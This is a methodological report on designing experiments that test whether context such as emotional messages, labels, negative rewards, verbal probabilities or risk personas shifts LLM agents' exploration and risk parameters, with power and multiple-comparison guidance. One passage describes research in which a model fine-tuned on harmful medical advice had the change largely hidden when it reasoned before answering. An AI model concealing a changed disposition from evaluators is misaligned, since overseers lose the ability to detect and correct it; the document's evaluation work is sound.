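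Temperature probably matters less when a model writes out its reasoning, because the final answer then mostly follows from the text before it. Zhang and colleagues found no systematic effect of temperature on their basic models, but they judged this by whether uncertainty ranges overlapped, which can't rule out small effects. Some hosted models also restrict the setting. Huang and colleagues wanted a temperature of 0.7 for Kimi-K2.6 but had to use 0.6.

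### Checks before changing the context

None of these studies reports a full set of checks on its fitted parameters. The checks require extra runs, but that is little work compared with running an experiment on context whose result nobody can interpret.

| Requirement | How to check it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The parameter is off its limits | Double the allowed range and refit. Then add ρ and refit again | The estimate follows the limit upwards, or drops sharply once ρ is in the model |
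| It is repeatable across runs | Collect two separate batches with the same model version but new reward sequences | The batches differ by more than their standard errors allow |
| Option order doesn't affect it | Reverse the order in half the runs, assign payoffs independently of position and fit each half separately | β, φ or a differs between the halves |
| It is distinct from sampling temperature | Refit at a lower and a higher temperature, with top-p at 1 and invalid answers counted separately | The parameter moves by as much as the smallest shift worth detecting |

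## Designing the context change and estimating its effect

Suppose a tester suspects that a frightened manager makes the deployment agent more willing to run untested scripts. The tester could add a message from a frightened manager to the prompt, run the agent a few dozen times and compare its φ with the baseline. If φ were higher, fear would be only one possible cause. Any extra message might have raised φ, or the provider might have updated the model between the two batches. A good design rules out these other explanations before the first run.

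### Building the two conditions

The tester first fixes the payoffs, so that the scripts have the same odds and track records in both conditions. The message must not add information about the scripts. It can include "I'm terrified this will go wrong", which expresses a feeling, but not "the new script nearly took us down last week", which is evidence that a sensible agent should respond to. If the experiment is about stakes, the prompt should state exactly how the payoffs change.

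The control is a message of the same length from the same manager, in the same place in the prompt, about something unrelated, such as the new parking arrangements. Running the agent with no message is also useful, but it can't replace the control, because a message expressing fear differs from no message in more than its emotion. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* lacks a matched control, since its emotional agents first describe how they feel in a scene of about 100 words, while its neutral agents just play the game.

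Even meaningless text can affect a model's answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model on harmful medical advice and found that reasoning before answering hid most of the resulting change in its answers. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler seemed to hide about half as much as reasoning did. Kaplan considers this estimate uncertain, and the filler was not in the prompt, but the result is still a good reason to make the control context as long as the one being tested.

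The subject of a message can matter as well as its emotion. The emotion study's sample angry scene is about a friend who loses a job, so it might affect a gambling agent through the idea of loss. A second control that describes the same events in a neutral tone would help to separate the effect of the subject from that of the emotion.

The tester should then check that the agent noticed the change. In a separate copy of the conversation, the tester can ask the agent what the consequences of a failure would be or, for an emotional message, what feeling it expresses. If the agent ignored a fearful message and its behavior didn't shift, the tester has learned little about how it responds to fear.

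### Running the conditions side by side

Each run with the frightened message should have a partner in the control condition with the same reward sequence and option order. When payoffs are fixed, it is best to index rewards by pull, so that the third pull of an arm gives the same reward whenever it happens. Drifting payoffs have to be indexed by round. Across pairs, the tester randomises the order of the options. The emotion study did much of this. It used 18 seeds, each with the same payoff schedule across conditions, and rotated the two good decks through all six possible pairs of positions.

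Pairing removes differences that come from lucky or unlucky reward sequences. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), comparing models on the same questions can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. The gain is probably smaller in a bandit task. Most of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons came from the models' own randomness, which pairing doesn't remove. Two paired runs also see different rewards once they choose differently.

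The two conditions should also alternate within one session, since Kaplan found that the same unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points across server instances. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) advises recording version identifiers and access dates and keeping the raw outputs, because providers update models without notice. The record should also include the sampling settings and thinking mode.

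Whether a shift is visible can depend on whether the model's reasoning is on. Compared with a version trained only on correct advice, Kaplan's model trained on three-quarters harmful data gave the safe answer about 1 point less often with reasoning on and 30 points less often with it off. That change came from training, but reasoning might hide the effect of a message in the same way, so both settings are worth testing.

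An easy way to test the whole procedure is to compare two batches of control runs as if they came from different conditions. Kaplan did this for 40 configurations on one set of questions, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of them, the number expected by chance.

### Why each context needs several wordings

Testing an agent with one frightened message shows how it responds to that message, but reveals little about how it responds to fear in general. Psychologists call the mistake of generalizing from such a test the fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment in which one experimenter finds a significant difference between some nouns and some verbs, and another, using different words, finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Both experimenters tested plenty of people but didn't account for their choice of words.

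The remedy is to use several texts for each context and to include the wording in the statistical model:

parameter = baseline + shift + wording effect + run effect

Suppose the parameter is φ. The baseline is its average over all the control messages, say 0.5. The shift, say 0.4, applies only to the frightened messages and is what the tester wants to know. The wording effect is how far one text moves φ from the average for its condition. The run effect covers everything that differs between runs of the same text, including the rewards, the model's randomness and the error in fitting φ to a limited number of choices. A frightened message with a wording effect of 0.3, in a run with an effect of −0.2, gives a φ of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.0.

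If the experiment uses only that message, more runs will average out the run effect, but the estimated shift will settle at 0.7. With a message whose wording effect is −0.5, it would settle at −0.1. Both figures assume that the control message has no wording effect. For β, which can't be negative, the equation works better on a log scale, where the shift is a ratio.

Statisticians call the wording a random effect. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), this means only that the researcher could have chosen other texts, and it doesn't require a random sample of all possible texts. In a hierarchical model, the runs of one text vary around that text's average, and the text averages vary around the average for their condition.

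Ignoring the wording effect can produce many false alarms. Suppose the run effects have a standard deviation of 1, the wording effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, and frightened messages have no effect on average. A tester compares one frightened message with one control, with 180 runs of each, and counts only the variation between runs as error. The tester will report a significant shift 64% of the time instead of 5%. With 720 runs of each, that rises to 81%, because the extra runs measure the difference between these two particular texts more precisely. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Confidence intervals that ignored variation in the measuring procedure missed the true value more often as the data grew.

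The effect of prompt wording varies by task, and the available estimates do not cover exploration parameters. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring a prompt's clauses moved a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made no clear difference. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) attributes 1% to 20% of the variation in models' preference rates to wording. In the safety ratings that Messing analysed, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation, and the choice of judge model mattered far more.

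*Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) addresses the more relevant question of whether rewording a prompt changes the effect of a context. It simulates 224 people who inject drugs, each under two housing conditions, and compares the effect of housing under an original and a paraphrased prompt. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two prompts gave the same direction of effect in 99% of profiles for injecting in public but in only 32% for overdose. Some mismatches may be between a small effect and none, since zero counts as its own direction. Even so, a tester who used only one of the prompts could have drawn the wrong conclusion about overdose.

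Kishore recommends writing six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent. For an emotional context, the texts should also describe different situations. Ten scenes with different causes of fear are more informative than ten paraphrases of a manager's fear of an outage, which show how the agent responds to that one scene. Kaplan's analysis likewise treats the six paraphrases of a question as one unit.

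### Early choices change what the agent learns

Context can also affect a run indirectly, through path dependence. A choice determines what the agent sees, which affects its later choices even if its parameters have not changed. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, an agent's early preference often lasted for the whole run. Suppose an anxious message changed only the first choice, from Planet X to Planet Y. More runs would then settle on Y, and the two conditions would differ for all 100 trials. If Y was the worse planet, the anxious agents would probably also earn less.

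Fitting a choice model helps because the model calculates the probability of each choice from that run's own history. If the formula were exactly right, the differences between histories wouldn't matter. But the fitted β for ε-greedy depended on the gaps between the arms, so a message that leads an agent into different situations could change the fitted β without changing how the agent chooses. The tester also loses control over what the agent knows. In the data of Zajkowski and colleagues, how good a machine was and how often the player had tried it were almost uncorrelated at the first free choice, but the correlation rose quickly after that.

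The solution is to show every condition the same fixed history and record only the next choice, as the dictated plays in the Horizon task do. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models a fixed history of a single pull. The prompt said that the model had already pulled the arm with the most appealing label and received a reward, which they set between −2 and 2. They then recorded whether the model switched to another arm. They shuffled the order of the arms in every run. Switching is a descriptive score, so one history can't separate φ from β, but several different histories can.

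If the agent answers with a single letter and the provider reveals token probabilities, the tester can read the probability of each choice. One call then gives the same information as a very large number of repeated choices, and the remaining variation comes from the texts and the histories. If the agent reasons before answering, the probability of the final letter mostly reflects the reasoning it has just written, so the tester has to sample the reasoning many times.

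With a fixed history, an agent may treat choices it never made differently from its own, and an agent that keeps written notes would need notes that match the history. Fixed histories also remove the indirect effects of the context change, which may do the most harm in deployment. If a message that expresses fear leads an agent to adopt a bad script on the first day and keep using it, only free runs will show the damage. It is best to use fixed histories to estimate the parameters and free runs to measure the consequences. Fixed histories of different lengths can also show whether the effect fades as the message gets further back in the history.

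### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs depends on d, the size of the shift divided by the standard deviation between runs.

1. With n runs in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/n) standard deviations.
2. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true shift must be 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in total.
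4. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8²/d², which is about 16/d².

Detecting a shift of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 180 runs per group, and detecting a shift of 0.9 requires about 20. Halving the shift quadruples the number of runs needed. Pairing reduces the number to about 16(1 − r)/d² pairs, where d is the shift in standard deviations and r is the correlation between paired runs. With r = 0.5, detecting a shift of 0.3 takes about 90 pairs.

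By this standard, several published experiments can detect only large shifts. With 18 matched runs per condition, the emotion study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations if matched runs were uncorrelated, or about 0.7 if their correlation was 0.5. Austin and colleagues used 20 runs at each reward value, enough to detect a change in switching of about 44 percentage points at any one value, although a test for a trend across all 41 values uses much more data. The statistics package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report statistics for fewer than 15 observations.

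These numbers exclude the wording effect. The next table includes it, with the same standard deviations as before (1 between runs and 0.3 between texts) and 180 runs per condition.

| Texts per condition | Runs per text | Standard error of the shift | Smallest shift detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 180 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

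With ten texts, no number of runs would bring the last figure below 0.38. Similarly, Kishore found that repeating one prompt five times raised a reliability coefficient for simulated ratings from 0.74 to 0.78, while using four different prompts once each raised it to 0.84.

The bottom row gives the smallest error, but with one run per text it is impossible to separate the effects of wording from differences between runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that testers who sample each prompt once may attribute chance differences to its wording. Thirty texts with six runs each is a reasonable compromise. Using very few texts also gives a poor estimate of how much wording matters. With four prompts, Kishore estimated the variance between them at 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996.

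It is safer to plan a study around the smallest shift that would matter in deployment than around the shift found in a pilot, because pilots tend to exaggerate the effects that stand out. Kaplan's preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 points on one set of questions, but new questions written for the same trait showed a drop of 12. A study designed to detect the larger drop would have needed 2.25 times as many questions to detect the smaller one as reliably.

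When a test finds no significant shift, the tester should report how large a shift it could have missed, which is much more informative than "not significant". Suppose 180 runs per group give an estimated shift of 0.05 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.105, and wording effects are negligible. The 90% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.22, so the data are compatible with a shift as large as about 0.22 standard deviations. Kaplan calls this figure an equivalence bound.

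### Counting runs instead of choices

A study with 180 runs of 100 trials in each condition has 18,000 choices per condition, and treating them as independent would make almost any shift look significant. Choices within a run aren't independent, because they depend on the same rewards and on each other. In the equal-payoff condition of *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, DeepSeek chose each planet 50% of the time on average at one setting, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points between runs. Independent choices would have given a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance was therefore 81 times as large, so a run of 100 choices estimated the average preference about as precisely as 1.2 independent choices would.

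The analysis can use one number per run, fit a hierarchical model with a level for runs, or compute the interval by repeatedly resampling the data. Resampling should draw whole texts with all their runs, or whole runs if wording doesn't vary. For a fixed total number of trials, more runs with fewer trials each usually give a more precise result. *How Many Participants?* reports that, in human reaction-time experiments, power kept rising as the same number of trials was spread over more people. But each bandit run still has to be long enough to include informative choices.

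*Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments that play recorded calls to primates, points out that testing one animal 20 times gives a sample size of one. Similarly, a thousand runs of one language model can establish that context shifts that model's dispositions, but a claim about language models in general requires a sample of models.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Testers usually want to know which models and which contexts show a shift, and each combination they test adds another chance of a false alarm. The emotion study tested four models with three agent designs each, for a total of 12 cells. If anger had no effect in any cell and the cells were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05. One of the study's tables compares anger with the neutral condition on four outcomes in each cell. Of these 48 comparisons, 2 are significant,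 while chance alone would produce 2.4 on average.

Holm's method corrects for multiple comparisons. The tester sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05. In one cell of the emotion study, anger made the agent settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, with a p-value of 0.0003. Multiplied by 12, this is 0.0036, and it would stay below 0.05 even with 100 comparisons. That result is hard to dismiss as chance, though it comes from one small model with one agent design.

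The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a tester reports as significant, so it suits a first search across many contexts. The software in *evalci* (2026) offers both methods and applies them to every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the final report.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also increases the sample size needed. With 12 cells and the strictest threshold, 0.05/12, the formula becomes about 27.5/d², so detecting a shift of 0.3 takes about 305 runs per group instead of 180. It may be better to name one main comparison in advance, such as the average shift across all cells, and treat the individual cells as exploratory.

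### One rise in switching with different causes

The following data are invented. Three agents behave identically with a control message, with β = 0.4, φ = 0 and ρ = 0. A frightened message halves β in agent A, raises φ to 0.5 in agent B, and lowers ρ to −2 in agent C, which makes C less likely to repeat its last choice. Every agent sees the same four fixed histories, each ending with a pull of the first arm. An arm's uncertainty S is 2 if it is the better-known arm, 6 if it is the less-known one, and 4 if both are equally known. The table shows how often each agent switches to the second arm.

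| Fixed history | Control, all agents | A: lower β | B: higher φ | C: lower ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arm 4 points ahead and better known | 17% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| First arm 4 points ahead, both equally known | 17% | 31% | 17% | 31% |
| First arm 4 points ahead and less known | 17% | 31% | 8% | 31% |
| Arms tied, first arm better known | 50% | 50% | 69% | 69% |

In the first row, switching rises from 17% to 31% in all three agents. Most situations in free runs are like this one, so a tester who counted switches in those runs could easily conclude that fear had the same effect on all three.

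The agents differ in the other rows. Agent B switches more only when switching leads to the less-known arm, and switches less when it would mean leaving that arm. Agents A and C differ only when the arms are tied. A's lower β then has no effect because neither arm is ahead, but C still tends to avoid repeating its last choice.

The parameters also follow from the percentages. The log-odds of staying with the first arm are β times its total lead, including the uncertainty bonus and perseveration. Only the 4-point gap changes between the first and last rows, so the log-odds differ by 4β. That difference is 0.8 − 0 for agent A, which gives a β of 0.2, and 0.8 − (−0.8) for B and C, so their β is still 0.4. Comparing the first and third rows in the same way gives φ. The percentages leave out sampling error. With 400 independent runs per cell, the standard error of a difference between two cells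 would be at most 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these patterns apart.

A change in φ can also have a cause that the table leaves out. In Zajkowski and colleagues' experiment, brain stimulation lowered the information bonus in long games by about 4.8 points, but the fitted bonus traded off against the payoff a player expects before seeing any evidence. A higher starting expectation raises the estimate for the less-known machine most, which looks much like a larger bonus. A frightened message could plausibly make the agent expect less from anything it has barely tried, which might appear in the fit as a drop in φ.

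Longer fixed histories reduce this confusion because evidence gradually replaces the starting expectation. Comparing long and short games also helps. In the same experiment, stimulation changed the difference between the two bonuses by about −3.1 points, and this effect was unrelated to changes in the starting expectation.

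## How wording changes exploration and risk-taking

A label, a minus sign or a word such as "likely" may change an agent's choices by changing how much the agent likes risk or the unknown, or just by changing the reward it expects from an option. The experiments on exploration report only descriptive scores, which can't distinguish these two effects. Some experiments on risk fit parameters, but the fits are often hard to interpret.

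### Labels that suggest which option is best

Austin and colleagues built a bandit task in which only the labels cause any difficulty. Three arms pay 75, 50 and 25 points, without noise in the main version, and the agent has ten rounds. They used four kinds of label:

- random strings such as "f4tjo5", as a control
- adjectives such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful"
- ranks, namely "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward"
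- labels that draw on general knowledge, such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer choosing a field

Austin and colleagues used prompts that described a bandit problem, a farm or a website that recommends clothes. A helpful assignment of labels put the most appealing label on the arm with a reward of 75, while a misleading one swapped the labels of the best and worst arms. The team ran each condition ten times on each of three models and recorded regret and the number of arms tried, but did not fit any exploration parameters.

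Regret is scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. Random choice would score 0.5. The algorithm UCB1, which ignores labels, scored 0.15. All of this regret came from trying every arm once, which lost 75 points out of a possible 500.

| Regret with helpful → misleading labels | OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks, bandit scenario | 0.04 → 0.79 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.13 → 0.27 |
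| Ranks, clothing scenario | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.90 | 0.15 → 0.22 |
| General knowledge, clothing scenario | 0.07 → 0.91 | 0.04 → 0.86 | 0.07 → 0.56 |
| Adjectives, bandit scenario | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.09 → 0.29 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| Random strings, bandit scenario | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Qwen got its perfect score of 0.00 without exploring. It chose the arm called "Highest Reward" in the first round and never tried another. When the ranks were misleading, the same behavior made Qwen do worse than chance, and OLMo recommended the worst item of clothing in every round of all ten runs.

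Gemini did better, but it had no limit on how long it could think, while the other two models had only 150 tokens. Misleading ranks still affected it in the bandit scenario with five arms, where its regret was 0.60 and it tried fewer than three arms on average.

These results don't show that labels shift φ or β. "Highest Reward" is a claim about the payoffs. If an agent believes the label, it has good reason to keep choosing that arm even after a disappointing result, because if the best arm pays only 25, the others must pay less.

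Gemini's written reasoning in one clothing run fits this explanation. The user lived in a cold climate, and the option with a reward of 75 was a tank top. Gemini never tried it, calling it "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. It also went back to a flannel shirt that had earned 25, although a T-shirt had earned 50, because flannel suited the weather. Gemini relied on its prior knowledge of clothes and gave too little weight to the rewards, which is different from avoiding the unknown. Adjectives usually had a smaller effect, and they are a somewhat cleaner test because "awful" gives less information about rewards than a rank does.

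Austin and colleagues also tried adding a warning that the labels might mislead, which reduced Qwen's regret from 0.79 to 0.47 in the bandit scenario with misleading ranks. Adding "Make sure to explore" reduced it further to 0.25. With helpful ranks, the same additions raised regret from 0.00 to 0.07 and then 0.17, because the agent used rounds to check labels that were true. The warning alone did not always help. When the farm's fields had misleading names, it raised Qwen's regret from 0.28 to 0.45.

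Ten runs per condition can establish only the largest of these effects. Even with the widest possible spread between runs, Qwen's rise from 0.00 to 0.79 would be about six standard errors, while Gemini's rise from 0.13 to 0.27 could be less than one. The paper also reports Qwen's regret with helpful adjectives in the bandit scenario as 0.09 in one table and 0.27 in another, for what appears to be the same condition.

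The scenario itself changed how much one model, OLMo, explored. With random strings as labels, OLMo tried an average of 2.5 of the three arms when the prompt called the task a bandit problem, 1.4 in the farm scenario and 1.2 in the clothing-recommendation scenario. The payoffs were identical, and every prompt said that each option had a fixed but unknown average. Qwen and Gemini tried all three arms in every scenario. OLMo probably associates the word "bandit" with textbook advice about exploring, so a tester who used only the bandit prompt would overestimate how much OLMo explores in other work.

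### Why negative rewards prompt more exploration

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the arms paid −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the arms stayed the same, but the agents explored much more. In the bandit scenario with misleading ranks, Qwen's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17. In the farm scenario with random strings, the number of arms OLMo tried rose from 1.4 to 2.8.

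A learner with fixed parameters can produce this apparent shift in exploration. Suppose a learner expects 0 points from any arm it hasn't tried and learns an arm's exact reward from one pull. Its β is 0.2, and it has no uncertainty bonus and no tendency to repeat its choices.

1. If its first arm pays 75, the other two arms look 75 points worse. The chance that it tries one of them next is less than one in a million.
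2. Even if its first arm pays 25, the worst of the positive rewards, that chance is only 1.3%.
3. If its first arm pays −25, the best of the negative rewards, both untried arms look 25 points better. It moves on 99.7% of the time.
4. The next arm disappoints it too, so it tries the third. Once it knows all three, it goes back to the one that pays −25.

With random labels, this learner would have an average regret of about 0.49 for positive rewards and 0.15 for negative ones. OLMo's average regret on the farm was 0.47 and 0.14, respectively. The match is imperfect because, with positive rewards, OLMo tried a second arm more often than this learner would. Still, changing the sign of the rewards produces nearly all of the difference in regret, even with β and φ unchanged.

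With random strings, Qwen tried all three arms even when rewards were positive, so something else must also have driven its exploration, such as an uncertainty bonus or a deliberate plan to test every arm once.

Austin and colleagues similarly suggest that models evaluate rewards against a scale learned in training. In their experiment with a single dictated pull, OLMo and Qwen became much more likely to switch once the reward fell below zero, as a strict learner expecting zero would. The effect of the reward's size was unclear. For Gemini, the effect of sign appeared mainly when it recommended clothes with labels that drew on general knowledge.

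The prompt may have supplied the expectation. It lists an "observed mean" for every arm, including untried ones, and the paper does not report what this entry shows before an arm's first pull. If the entry is 0, the agent could have read that as an estimate of the arm's mean reward.

A tester could check this by stating the range of rewards. One prompt would say that every arm gives between 0 and 100 points, and the other would say between −100 and 0. An agent that expects the middle of the range would then rate 75 and −25 equally, since both are 25 points above its expectation. If the agent still switched more after −25, its starting expectation would not be enough to explain the effect. The tester could also fit the starting value of an untried arm as a parameter alongside β and φ.

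The issue can easily come up in real work. The deployment agent might try every untested script if its log records minutes of downtime as negative scores, but stay with the first script it ran if the log records minutes of uptime instead.

### Gains, losses and models that calculate

For their questions with stated odds, Ge and colleagues used three pairs of lotteries:

- a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96
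- an 80% chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500
- a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4

In the loss version of each pair, the same amounts were losses. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro) mostly chose the option with the better average payoff, and their choices changed little with the order of the options or with whether the amounts were gains or losses. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) changed their answers with both of these factors and with the kind of explanation the prompt requested. Comparisons within families of open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

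"Framing" is a slightly misleading name for the gain/loss comparison, because the loss version changes the payoffs as well as the wording. The certain option changes from winning 3,500 to losing 3,500. The consistency score is also unusual because it is highest when an agent chooses opposite options in the two versions. An agent that compares averages does this by gambling for the 5,000 gain and accepting the certain loss of 3,500. The typical person in prospect theory also chooses opposite options, taking the certain gain and gambling to avoid the loss.

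But an agent that always takes the certain option gets the worst possible score, even though it is perfectly consistent in avoiding variance, while an agent that chooses by coin toss gets a perfect score. The conversational models' low scores could therefore come partly from consistent caution or from a habit of picking the option in a particular position. People scored well partly because the analysis pooled their choices, which tends to bring choice rates closer to 50%.

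The fitted parameters have related problems. The table gives the curvature a and separate values of β for gains and losses, first for stated odds and then for lists of past payoffs. (The β values are large because Ge and colleagues rescaled the payoffs before fitting.)

| | a, odds | β gains, odds | β losses, odds | a, list | β gains, list | β losses, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 1,000 | 802 | 1.01 | 460 | 1,000 |
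| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.81 | 815 | 857 | 0.98 | 147 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 205 | 0.01 | 1.53 | 0.01 | 39 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.93 | 27 | 42 | 1.57 | 2.61 | 14 |
| People | 0.87 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 7 | 7 |

The curvature is as hard to determine for GPT-5.1 as it was for people. Its a is 0.87 (mildly risk-averse) here, but 1.33 (clearly risk-seeking) in the fit with a single β and a loss-aversion parameter. Both values, each combined with the probability weights from its own fit, predict the same choices in all six questions. Ge and colleagues' 95% interval for GPT-5.1, from 1.28 to 1.35, does not contain their estimate of 0.87.

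The β of 0.01 for losses, the lowest value the fit allowed, also needs careful interpretation. Ge and colleagues take it to mean that people and GPT-4.1 chose almost at random between losses. In their formula, however, the value of a loss mirrors the value of the same gain, so an agent that prefers the gamble for gains must prefer the certain option for losses, and the reverse. The formula cannot describe an agent that prefers the certain option in both cases. The closest fit for such an agent has a β near zero for losses, which makes a steady preference look like random choice.

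The reasoning models' consistency across wordings is easier to explain. An average comes out the same whichever option the prompt lists first, so a model that calculates averages will be consistent without having any particular attitude to risk. This consistency may not carry over to decisions in which the agent can't calculate an average, as the models' inconsistent bids in the St. Petersburg game suggest.

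### From stated odds to past results

Agents in real work see logs more often than stated odds, so Ge and colleagues replaced the odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made much the same choices as before. The conversational models and most of the open reasoning models moved far away from choosing the option with the better average payoff, so training for reasoning gives only partial protection against this shift. Based on its fitted values, GPT-4.1 seemed decisive about gains and random about losses with stated odds, but the reverse with lists. Unlike the models, people came closer to choosing by averages when they saw lists.

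A list of sampled outcomes gives an agent different information from the odds that produced it. In 20 draws, an event with a 10% chance fails to appear 12% of the time. For the lottery with a 33% chance of 100, the average of 20 draws has a standard error of about 10 points, while the two options differ in expected value by 0.36 points. Luck almost entirely determines which option looks better in the list, so a sensible agent will often choose differently after reading the list than after reading the odds.

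This probably doesn't explain the conversational models' results. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to the benchmark of choosing the option with the better average, which suggests that Ge and colleagues calculated the benchmark from the lists. The conversational models may have read the lists badly. A test on finished histories, like that of Harris and Slivkins, would show whether they did.

### When "likely" replaces a number

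Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, replaced percentages with words such as "likely". They first measured each model's risk attitude with percentages, using 35 pairs of lotteries from an earlier study of people and sampling each pair 256 times. To stop the models from comparing expected values, they switched off reasoning in five open models and told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash not to calculate them.

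They then checked whether prospect theory described the choices at all. A fit counted as reliable if its predicted choice rates were off by no more than 20 percentage points on average and its log-likelihood was at least 10% better than that of random guessing. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed both criteria. The predicted rates for Llama were off by 33 points.

Passing didn't guarantee sensible parameters. Qwen2.5-7B passed with a loss aversion of 0.01, which would mean the prospect of losing money hardly affects its choices. GPT-5-Mini passed with a loss aversion of exactly 4, which is probably the upper limit of the search.

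The choice rule of Wang and colleagues also has no β, which is the same as fixing β at 1, so differences in noise have to show up in the other parameters. In one of their pairs, the first option is a 30% chance of 40 and otherwise 10, and the second is a 10% chance of 68 and otherwise 5. The averages are 19 and 11.3. A risk-neutral agent with a β of 0.2 would pick the first option 82% of the time. With β fixed at 1, it would do so 99.95% of the time, so the fit has to lower the curvature to about 0.55 to explain the 82%. The fitted curvatures ran from 0.43 to 0.60, which Wang and colleagues describe as risk aversion, but some of this may be noise.

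One experiment tested how models treat verbal probabilities by offering them a choice between a numerical chance of winning $100 and, for example, being "likely" to win $100. A model's switching point for a word is the numerical chance at which it showed no preference between the two options.

| Word | People's interpretation | GPT-5-Mini switches at | Gemini-2.5-Flash switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
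| almost certain | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| likely | 80% | 50% | 46% |
| possible | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| unlikely | 25% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-5-Mini would therefore choose a stated 5% chance of $100 over a "possible" win. It may interpret "possible" as almost no chance, or as something like 60% but strongly avoid vague odds. The latter would be ambiguity aversion, which is closer to a negative φ than to a preference about known risks. A switching point reflects both the model's interpretation of the word and its attitude to vague odds. Asking the model what percentage the word means would help to separate them.

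Finally, Wang and colleagues rewrote the lotteries for the five open models, replacing the percentages with words that each model treated as roughly equivalent. This changed the fitted parameters, often by a lot. Mistral-7B's loss aversion rose from 0.57 to 2.26 when only the riskier option used words, but fell to 0.27 when both did. They conclude that models reveal different preferences when the same uncertainty is expressed in words.

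The rewording sometimes changed the probabilities, though. For Qwen2.5-32B, 10% and 90% became "somewhat likely" and "almost certain". Its switching points for these phrases were 46% and 97.5%, or 32% and 68% after rescaling to add up to 100%, so the new lottery was quite different from the old one. The rewritten prompts could also be incoherent, as when Llama was told it was "likely" to win one amount and "almost certain" to win another, although it could win only one.

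Comparing parameters also requires a reliable fit before and after the wording changes. Only Mistral-7B met the study's criteria both with percentages and with words in both options. Its probability weighting parameter rose from 0.58, which overweights small probabilities, to 1.33, which underweights them. With percentages, Qwen2.5-32B had the best fit of the open models, but it failed both criteria when both options used words. The experiment gives good reason to think that verbal probabilities change choices, at least in small models without reasoning, but little reliable evidence about which parameter changes.

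### Telling a model to be cautious or bold

Unlike incidental wording such as labels, signs and verbal odds, a risk persona specifies the attitude the model should take to risk. If an agent takes fewer risks after reading "you prefer to avoid risk", its disposition may have become more cautious, or it may just be following an instruction.

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, tested eight personas on Llama-3.3-70B, with 50 agents for each. In each of 120 rounds, an agent chose one of nine locations. Location 1 earned 1 point, location 2 earned 4, and so on up to 81 for location 9, but a predator was more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and an attack lost the agent 10 points. The agent had to learn the danger from experience. The fitted risk curvature works like the parameter *a*, with 1 meaning risk-neutral. Agents without a persona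 had a curvature of 0.65, compared with 0.74 for people.

| What the persona tells the agent | Fitted curvature |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking is unwise, so lean towards the safer option | 0.00 |
| Seek the highest average payoff, and weigh gain and loss evenly | 0.33 |
| Weigh risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Risk-taking is worthwhile, so lean towards the bolder option | 1.40 |

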